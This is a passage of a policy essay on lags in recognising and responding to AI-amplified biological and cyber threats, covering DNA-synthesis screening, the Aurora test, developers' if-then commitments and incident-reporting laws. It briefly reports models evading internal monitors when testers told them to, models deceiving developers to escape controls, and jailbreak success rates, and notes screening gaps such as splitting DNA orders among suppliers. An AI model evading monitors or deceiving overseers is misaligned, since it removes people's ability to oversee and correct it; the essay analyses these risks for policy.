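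There could still be earlier signs, because an attacker might fail several times, as Aum Shinrikyo did, or start with something that doesn't spread. AI may increase the number of clumsy attempts, since it attracts people who could not have tried before. But a failed attempt in a private laboratory usually leaves no victims, and the only sign Aum's neighbours noticed was the smell.

People might not learn anything about AI from a moderate outbreak either. Scientists still dispute where COVID-19 came from, despite years of work and worldwide attention. A pathogen's genes might not show whether a chatbot advised the person who made it. As with hacking, an AI company's records would help only if the attacker had used its service, and an attacker who split the questions among several accounts would leave much less evidence. People might then treat the outbreak as natural, as investigators did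 in Oregon, and strengthen food hygiene or border checks while the same AI help remained available to the next attacker.

### DNA-synthesis screening from 2002 to 2026

Screening of DNA orders, one defence against this kind of attack, has a long enough record for us to measure the delay. A company that makes DNA to order screens by checking who the customer is and comparing the requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens before shipping.

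In 2002, scientists at Stony Brook in New York announced that they had built a working poliovirus from synthetic DNA, without using any natural virus. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) recount in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* that Eckard Wimmer, one of the scientists, described the work as a warning about terrorists. In 2004, the Harvard geneticist George Church proposed that companies screen every order for synthetic DNA, and that a clearinghouse look for related orders placed with other suppliers.

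In June 2006 a reporter for the *Guardian* invented a company and had a tiny fragment of the smallpox genome delivered to a house in London. That December a federal advisory board recommended that the government require the researchers it funds to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. The government adopted a rule of this kind in November 2026, almost twenty years later.

Officials had reasons to wait. The working group that considered the board's report in 2007 preferred voluntary guidance because it would be easier to update as the science changed and would not require a new regulatory system. Several companies had also begun to screen orders on their own early in the decade, one of them with software that it agreed to test after the anthrax letters. In 2009, five large suppliers founded a consortium with a common procedure. The government issued its voluntary guidance in 2010,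 and a 2015 review found that most companies followed it.

Some specialists thought the danger was exaggerated because turning DNA into a working pathogen takes practical skill that can't be downloaded, and because attackers have other ways to obtain pathogens. These objections were stronger in 2006 than they are now. In 2018, Canadian researchers published a method for building horsepox, a large virus related to smallpox, although many had thought that building it was infeasible.

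When screening is voluntary, a company can also undercut its rivals by not paying experts to examine suspicious orders. This advantage grew as the price of DNA fell, because paying the experts took up more of each sale. In 2009 two of the largest suppliers proposed a cheaper, fully automatic check, but withdrew it within months after critics called it less effective. In 2024 researchers reported a test in which 36 of 38 suppliers sent them disguised DNA from which a skilled person could have reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus. The industry consortium called the test misleading, because suppliers knew that the orders came from people connected with well-known laboratories at MIT. That is a fair objection to using the test to judge what the companies would sell to a stranger, but it does not explain why the sequences passed screening.

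The federal government first made screening compulsory, on paper, in October 2023, when President Biden's AI order directed agencies to require the researchers they fund to buy from suppliers that screen. The resulting framework was due to take effect on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. Epstein and colleagues write that in the gap that followed, some scientists did not know which guidance still applied.

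The replacement came on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological risks, describes the new requirements. Federally funded life scientists must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check their customers and use NIST-verified software to screen every order of 50 or more genetic letters. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that verified software has not approved. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding for up to five years. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers simply declared that they complied.

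The policy takes full effect in October 2027. The recognition lag, from the poliovirus of 2002 to Biden's order, was about 21 years. The decision lag was three more years because the first set of measures did not last, and installation will take almost another year. The total hardening time is about 25 years, and that is for only part of the market. Counting from the advisory board's 2006 report instead shortens the total by four years.

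Privately funded laboratories and individuals can still buy from anyone. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese article based on reporting by *Science*, gives several specialists' reactions to the policy. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed it but worried that someone could get around it by dividing an order among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that it does not cover the many benchtop machines already in use. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that NIST would get the money for so much work in so little time.

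Congress could extend the duty to all sales, and bills to do so are before both chambers. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined scientists and DNA manufacturers in asking for such a law in an open letter, which FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) introduces. Industries rarely ask for regulation, but the manufacturers that already screen would gain from a rule that bound their competitors.

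The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025, and Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expect the law to pass in 2027. Britain has voluntary guidance. China has no national policy, although some of its largest suppliers have joined the industry consortium. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, report that outsiders can identify screening at only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers worldwide. Some of the others may screen without advertising it. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, set a target of more than 80% of suppliers by 2030.

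Mehta and Hopkins count three federal actions on synthetic DNA screening between 2006 and 2018 and 18 since 2022. No publicly known attack with synthetic DNA prompted these actions. Mehta and Hopkins attribute the increase to the pandemic, to demonstrations that scientists could rebuild viruses, and to concern about AI. Most of the 18 were nonbinding reports, letters and bills. Still, the case is evidence that governments can act on demonstrations and arguments before an attack, though here that took more than two decades.

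### Why computer attacks give better warning

Attacks on computers happen constantly, so defenders soon have an example to study. They can often examine the tools, find the flaw and repair it. Less than a week after PHP2Shell, CISA ordered federal agencies to act. Biological attacks are much rarer. Clauset and colleagues' database lists 19 biological and chemical attacks, or about one every two years worldwide. Defences against a new disease also take longer to develop. The first COVID-19 vaccines to complete large trials won approval about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast.

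However, cyber losses have a heavier tail, and one flaw can easily spread harm to thousands of networks, so a country could see hundreds of moderate attacks and then one that stopped its hospitals. The moderate attacks would at least have given it a reason to separate networks and test backups, which also help against a large attack. In biology, a moderate attack may never come, or may involve a poison that requires quite different defences.

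Biological defenders do have one advantage. An attacker who needs synthetic DNA must get it from one of several hundred suppliers or from a machine sold by one of a few manufacturers, whereas a hacker can work from any computer. A supplier that checks its orders can notice an attempt before a pathogen exists, much as the staff who dealt with Harris did. Under the new American policy, verified screening software will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. If officials compare the reports, as Church suggested in 2004, screening could provide some of the small warnings that a contagious disease would not. In the formula, screening lowers *r* from an outbreak to a suspicious order.

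Some preparations do not depend on recognising an attack. 王 reports that Gronvall considers screening only one tool among many and wants more money for vaccines and hospital readiness, which would help whether a pandemic was natural or deliberate. An epidemic of any origin is as good a warning as an attack that these measures are needed, though governments have been slow to act on the warning from COVID-19.

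## Deciding in advance what evidence will trigger action

People judging a warning under pressure can usually find a reason to wait. They can guard against this by deciding in advance what evidence will trigger action and what that action will be. Naming the evidence in advance shortens the recognition lag (R) to the time needed to run a test and read the result. Also choosing the measures in advance removes most of the decision lag (D). The implementation lag (I) remains unless someone has already started the work.

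### How an if-then commitment works

An if-then commitment names a capability and the defences that must be in place before anyone uses a model that has it. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, gives an example involving chemical and biological weapons. The "if" part is a tripwire, which a model crosses if it could give a college-educated novice with perhaps $50,000 and six months more than a 10 per cent chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer must then ensure that users reliably fail to get such advice and that terrorists are highly unlikely to steal the model's parameters. A developer that cannot do this should not release the model, or even store it.

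Nobody can test for this tripwire directly, because the experiment would involve making the weapon. Developers instead give models easier tasks, such as questions about chemistry and biology. A model that does badly is probably far from the tripwire, but one that does well isn't necessarily close. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, so that the developer acts when tests show that the capability may be near.

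The buffer shortens R by shifting the burden of proof to the developer, which must act unless it can show that the model is still well short of the danger. In most disputes over a threat, nothing happens until the worried people have convinced the others. People who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive can also support the same commitment, because those who expect it late expect the commitment to require little more than the tests.

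### ASL-3 and "High": two precautions in 2025

Anthropic's policy sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASL). ASL-3 is for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. On 22 May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for its new model Claude Opus 4, although it had not determined whether the model required them. Anthropic reported that the model had done clearly better than its predecessor on some related tasks.

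The safeguards included programs that monitor conversations and block dangerous answers about such weapons. More than 100 security controls protected the model's parameters. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's computers, so that stealing the enormous parameter files would take long enough for staff to notice.

OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the product as having "High" biological and chemical capability, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT agent system card* acknowledges that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the product could do this. According to Fortune (2025), the resulting safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and flagging some for expert review.

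Both companies acted before any known attack, so they had no recognition lag for their own products. Anthropic could also move quickly because it had started early, publishing its plans for ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024, seven months before it needed them. If it had waited for Opus 4's test results, it would have had to delay the model or release it with weaker protection.

These may have been false alarms, since the small laboratory trial described earlier found no clear sign that models from that summer helped novices. But the precautions only used some extra computing power and occasionally blocked a harmless question, and Anthropic said it could remove them if the model turned out to be safer than feared. A low threshold for action makes sense for measures like these, but would be harder to defend for a measure that closed a laboratory or cost billions.

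### Commitments that their authors can rewrite

Eight days before activating ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the standard. The earlier version did not require the company to stop highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new one also excluded other state-compromised insiders and sophisticated insiders in general. Anthropic called the revision minor, but when a company narrows a standard just before having to meet it, outsiders may suspect that it could not have met the old one. *ChatGPT Agent*, a commentary on the July release, calls OpenAI's security standard vague and says outsiders have practically no way to disprove a claim that the company has met it.

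Both developers have since loosened larger promises. OpenAI's original 2023 framework allowed it to release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower. According to Fortune (2025), the company said in April 2025 that it would consider releasing high-risk models with suitable precautions, and even a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

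Anthropic had promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 and had published four more versions by July. The latest, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic still promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological weapons, but many of its other safety goals are now public targets on which it grades itself.

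Anthropic's reason is that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. This resembles Tan's argument that restraint by one side achieves nothing if its rival will deploy anyway. Karnofsky anticipated this problem and suggested that early commitments include an escape clause for when a developer outside the system is close to building a more capable model. Announcing such a clause in advance is more honest than rewriting the commitment later, but it releases the careful developer from the commitment just when the race is closest and the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

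Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded such promises from any developer were worthless. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues more broadly that someone writing a commitment in 2020 might have listed deceptive behaviour by an AI as grounds for a pause, yet models have since shown it and development has continued. This is partly hindsight, since nobody signed that commitment. Still, forecasters may have done much the same with the virology test.

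GPT-6 Astra was a harder test of OpenAI's framework than ChatGPT agent had been. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines "Critical" capability as one that could open unprecedented routes to severe harm. In August 2026, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused whatever internal work on the model did not meet stricter security rules. It later confirmed that Astra had crossed the threshold, and released it with safeguards on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement.

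Recognition therefore took days, but OpenAI had not planned its full response. As of 2025, it had not yet worked out what to do about Critical capabilities, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested protections. Some training had already stopped for two weeks because of the Hugging Face break-in, so the framework did not cause all of the delay.

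In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into harmful hacking, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor. Other safeguards might have caught the rest. OpenAI initially gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking functions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to try.

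A developer can also act without a binding promise. On 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping its unconditional commitment, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). Its chief executive announced the pause in an essay that also proposes principles for legislation (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). A hospital or a ministry cannot plan around such decisions, because they depend on what one company's leaders think at the time.

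Laws can make it harder for developers to rewrite their safety commitments. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They may still weaken the framework, but they must publish any substantial change, with their reasons, within 30 days. The state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation.

### Tripwires for the owners of vulnerable systems

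All these commitments bind developers. They can lengthen the window W by keeping a capability from attackers, but they do not fix vulnerable equipment such as pump controllers, and they stop helping once an open-weight model has the same capability. Governments and the owners of vulnerable systems could use the same tests to decide when to start hardening those systems. In 2024, Transformer, a publication about AI, described a proposal of this kind for a blueprint that matches particular capabilities or harms to policy responses. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) also recommends contingency plans with concrete triggers, such as an AI system that can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help.

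Such a trigger has to come early. In the water-utility example, most plants would be five to six months late even if a test result automatically released the money on the day the dangerous model appeared. The ministry therefore needs a trigger that a weaker model would set off first.

Suppose the danger begins when models can reliably complete a hacking task that would take a person 20 hours, and the length of the tasks they can complete doubles every *d* months. To get *b* months of notice, the ministry should set its tripwire at

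*L* = 20 × 2^(−*b*/*d*) hours

Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that the doubling time, *d*, was 4.7 months. At that rate, a tripwire of eight to ten hours gives five to six months of notice. If the doubling time were three months, the same notice would require a tripwire of five to six hours. The newest models were well above the institute's trend, so the lower tripwire is safer.

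This arithmetic assumes steady progress, but progress is hard to predict. Anthropic's first policy included a similar buffer, based on a sixfold increase in the scale of a model. A year later the company admitted that its techniques could not give confident predictions of this kind. A low tripwire also means more false alarms. The ministry could limit their cost by attaching cheap steps to early results and expensive ones to later results. It might require each utility to list its exposed controllers when a model completes five-hour tasks, and release money to replace them when a model completes ten-hour tasks.

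The owners would also need a duty to act when the trigger is met. Without that duty, a test result is only another warning, and the owner of a small water company may never hear of it.

### What California and the EU require developers to report

Karnofsky thinks if-then commitments suit dangers that arrive as a few large events better than those that build up through many small ones. A steady rise in AI-assisted fraud, for example, might never trigger a commitment. For such threats, governments need incident counts. Incident reports can shorten the discovery delay, and once analysts pool them, they can also shorten R.

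SB 53 requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. The term covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a model's parameters, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a developer loses control of a model, with the same result;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
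- a model deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 adds deadlines for the first report. Most of the largest developers signed it, but Meta did not.

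| Rule | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| SB 53 | Other critical safety incident | 15 days |
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of a model's parameters | 5 days |
| EU code | Death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, property, the environment or basic rights | 15 days |

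These deadlines are short, but the thresholds leave out much of what happened in 2025 and 2026. SB 53 would probably not have covered the Claude Code espionage campaign, which caused no known deaths or injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in damage. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal might not have qualified either. Even if it had, the Australian government would not have learned of it from a confidential report to a Californian office. California will publish only combined, anonymous figures, once a year from 2027.

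Developers also cannot report misuse they cannot see, such as most of the ARTEX attacks. Victims would be the best source, but the federal rule that would require critical infrastructure operators to report attacks was still unfinished in November 2026.

An investigation can shorten the delay by identifying what went wrong and who should fix it. The Cyber Safety Review Board, since disbanded, published its findings in April 2024, about nine months after Microsoft disclosed the Chinese break-in to its email service. Egan and Nie report that Microsoft accepted responsibility and said it was working on all 16 of the board's recommendations. The AI board they propose would probably be no faster, so it would help more with policy than with an attack in progress. Companies may also hide their mistakes from a board that can embarrass them. Australia's new review board, which Egan and Nie say drew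 on the American one, tries to avoid this by investigating without assigning fault.

### The Aurora generator test of 2007

A demonstration may convince officials who doubt a written warning. On 4 March 2007, researchers at the Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a 27-ton diesel generator by sending it commands over a network. The Department of Homeland Security had paid for the experiment, called Aurora, to find out whether hackers could physically destroy equipment as well as switch it off.

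A generator that feeds a power grid has to turn in step with it. The researchers reprogrammed a digital relay, a device meant to protect the generator, so that it briefly disconnected the machine and reconnected it out of step. The grid wrenched the heavy rotor back into step. After a few repetitions, the generator was shaking, smoking and useless. The attack took about three minutes and used some 30 lines of code.

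The demonstration convinced the department quickly, but the repairs were slow. In June 2007 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, the industry's standards body, advised power companies how to protect themselves. CNN broadcast a video of the test in September. The standards body then assured a House subcommittee that companies were acting on its advice, and in May 2008 subcommittee members accused it of giving assurances it could not support. The standards body issued a more formal recommendation in October 2010, three years and seven months after the test. Companies now had to report their progress but still did not have to install the remedy.

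Federal regulators approved the first binding cybersecurity standards for the grid ten months after the Aurora test, but the test did not prompt the standards body to write them, because it had already submitted them in 2006. The standards also did not specifically require the Aurora remedy.

Secrecy was part of the problem, because the government restricted the technical details and many of the engineers who would have to fix the weakness could not study it. Some engineers also doubted that the experiment was realistic, since a real attacker would have to reach the relay and get past other protections against reconnecting out of step. They could not easily settle the question without the details. In 2014 the department mistakenly released about 840 pages on the test in response to a request about an unrelated hacking campaign also called Aurora.

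Nobody had clear authority to order a quick repair. In 2008 the chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission asked Congress for emergency powers over cyber threats to the grid. Congress gave such a power to the Energy Department in December 2015, almost nine years after the test.

A demonstration to the people who control the vulnerable systems can bring faster results. In June 1997, a National Security Agency team used publicly available tools to break into US military networks in an exercise called Eligible Receiver. Eighteen months later, the Pentagon set up a task force to defend its networks, though real break-ins in February 1998 had added to the pressure.

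Aurora shortened R for the officials who paid for it but did little to shorten D. Mythos Preview did better, partly because Anthropic let companies try the model on their own software. A company that sees a flaw in its own product has less reason to doubt the demonstration than one watching a video of someone else's generator, and it can start fixing the flaw itself. This method is much harder to use safely for biological threats, because a convincing demonstration could show attackers what to do.

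### Plans, money and legal powers

Plans made before a crisis mainly shorten D, as CISA's June directive did during the PHP2Shell emergency. A legal power without a plan can produce a quick but clumsy order, like TSA's July 2021 pipeline directive.

Waiting for funding can delay action as much as the law can. In February 2016 President Obama asked Congress for $1.9 billion to fight the Zika virus, which was already causing birth defects in Latin America. Congress approved $1.1 billion at the end of September, more than seven months later. Officials had accepted the threat long before then, and they used money left over from the fight against Ebola until Congress acted.

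In 2021, Congress created a reserve for responding to cyberattacks and gave it $100 million over five years. CISA can spend the money once the Secretary of Homeland Security declares that a significant incident has happened or is about to happen. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, so if they all needed help at once, the whole fund would provide about $2,000 each.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that governments without prepared options will tend to either crack down or accept whatever happens. In their view, the American government soon risked overreacting to Mythos. Ten days after choosing a voluntary testing scheme, it banned foreign access to two Anthropic models. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, had suggested that developers should have to prove new models safe before release, as drug companies do. Their clearest example of forced acceptance is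 a possible future shortage of computing power, in which the government could not recall chips that companies had already sold abroad.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect intelligence and military agencies to take charge if civilian ones lack the staff. Those agencies would tend to test models in secret and restrict them, and outsiders would have few ways to object. Leicht and Phillips-Robins would instead expand the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's civilian AI testing body. The center would prepare tests for open-weight models on the assumption that attackers will remove the safeguards. They would also start monitoring for dangerous pathogens in advance.

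In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call for governments to build the technical and legal means to halt AI development worldwide before there is agreement to use them. They also say that more research is needed on what emergency plan would suit governments and AI developers.

The objection to such powers is that governments keep them and extend their use. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year since. The ban on Anthropic's models is a more direct example. Leicht and Phillips-Robins suspect that a developer's relations with the government mattered at least as much as safety. A standing power over AI models could make it easier to punish a company that displeased the president.

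But officials imposed the ban without a specific power to do so, by stretching an old law. Without a prepared power, officials in a crisis will therefore probably improvise one with fewer limits. The Energy Department's emergency power over the grid is a better model. The president must first declare an emergency in writing, and the department's order lapses after 15 days unless the president declares in writing that the emergency continues. A law granting a similar power over AI models could also require the government to show its evidence to independent testers and allow the developer to appeal to a court.

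Expiry dates restrain a government only if someone is willing to refuse a renewal, and the Iran emergency gives reason to doubt that anyone will. Other preparations carry much less risk of abuse. A government would have little use for a reserve fund for water utilities, a tested repair order for federal computers or a warehouse of masks if it wanted to punish a company, and officials can prepare all three without agreeing on how dangerous the next AI model will be.
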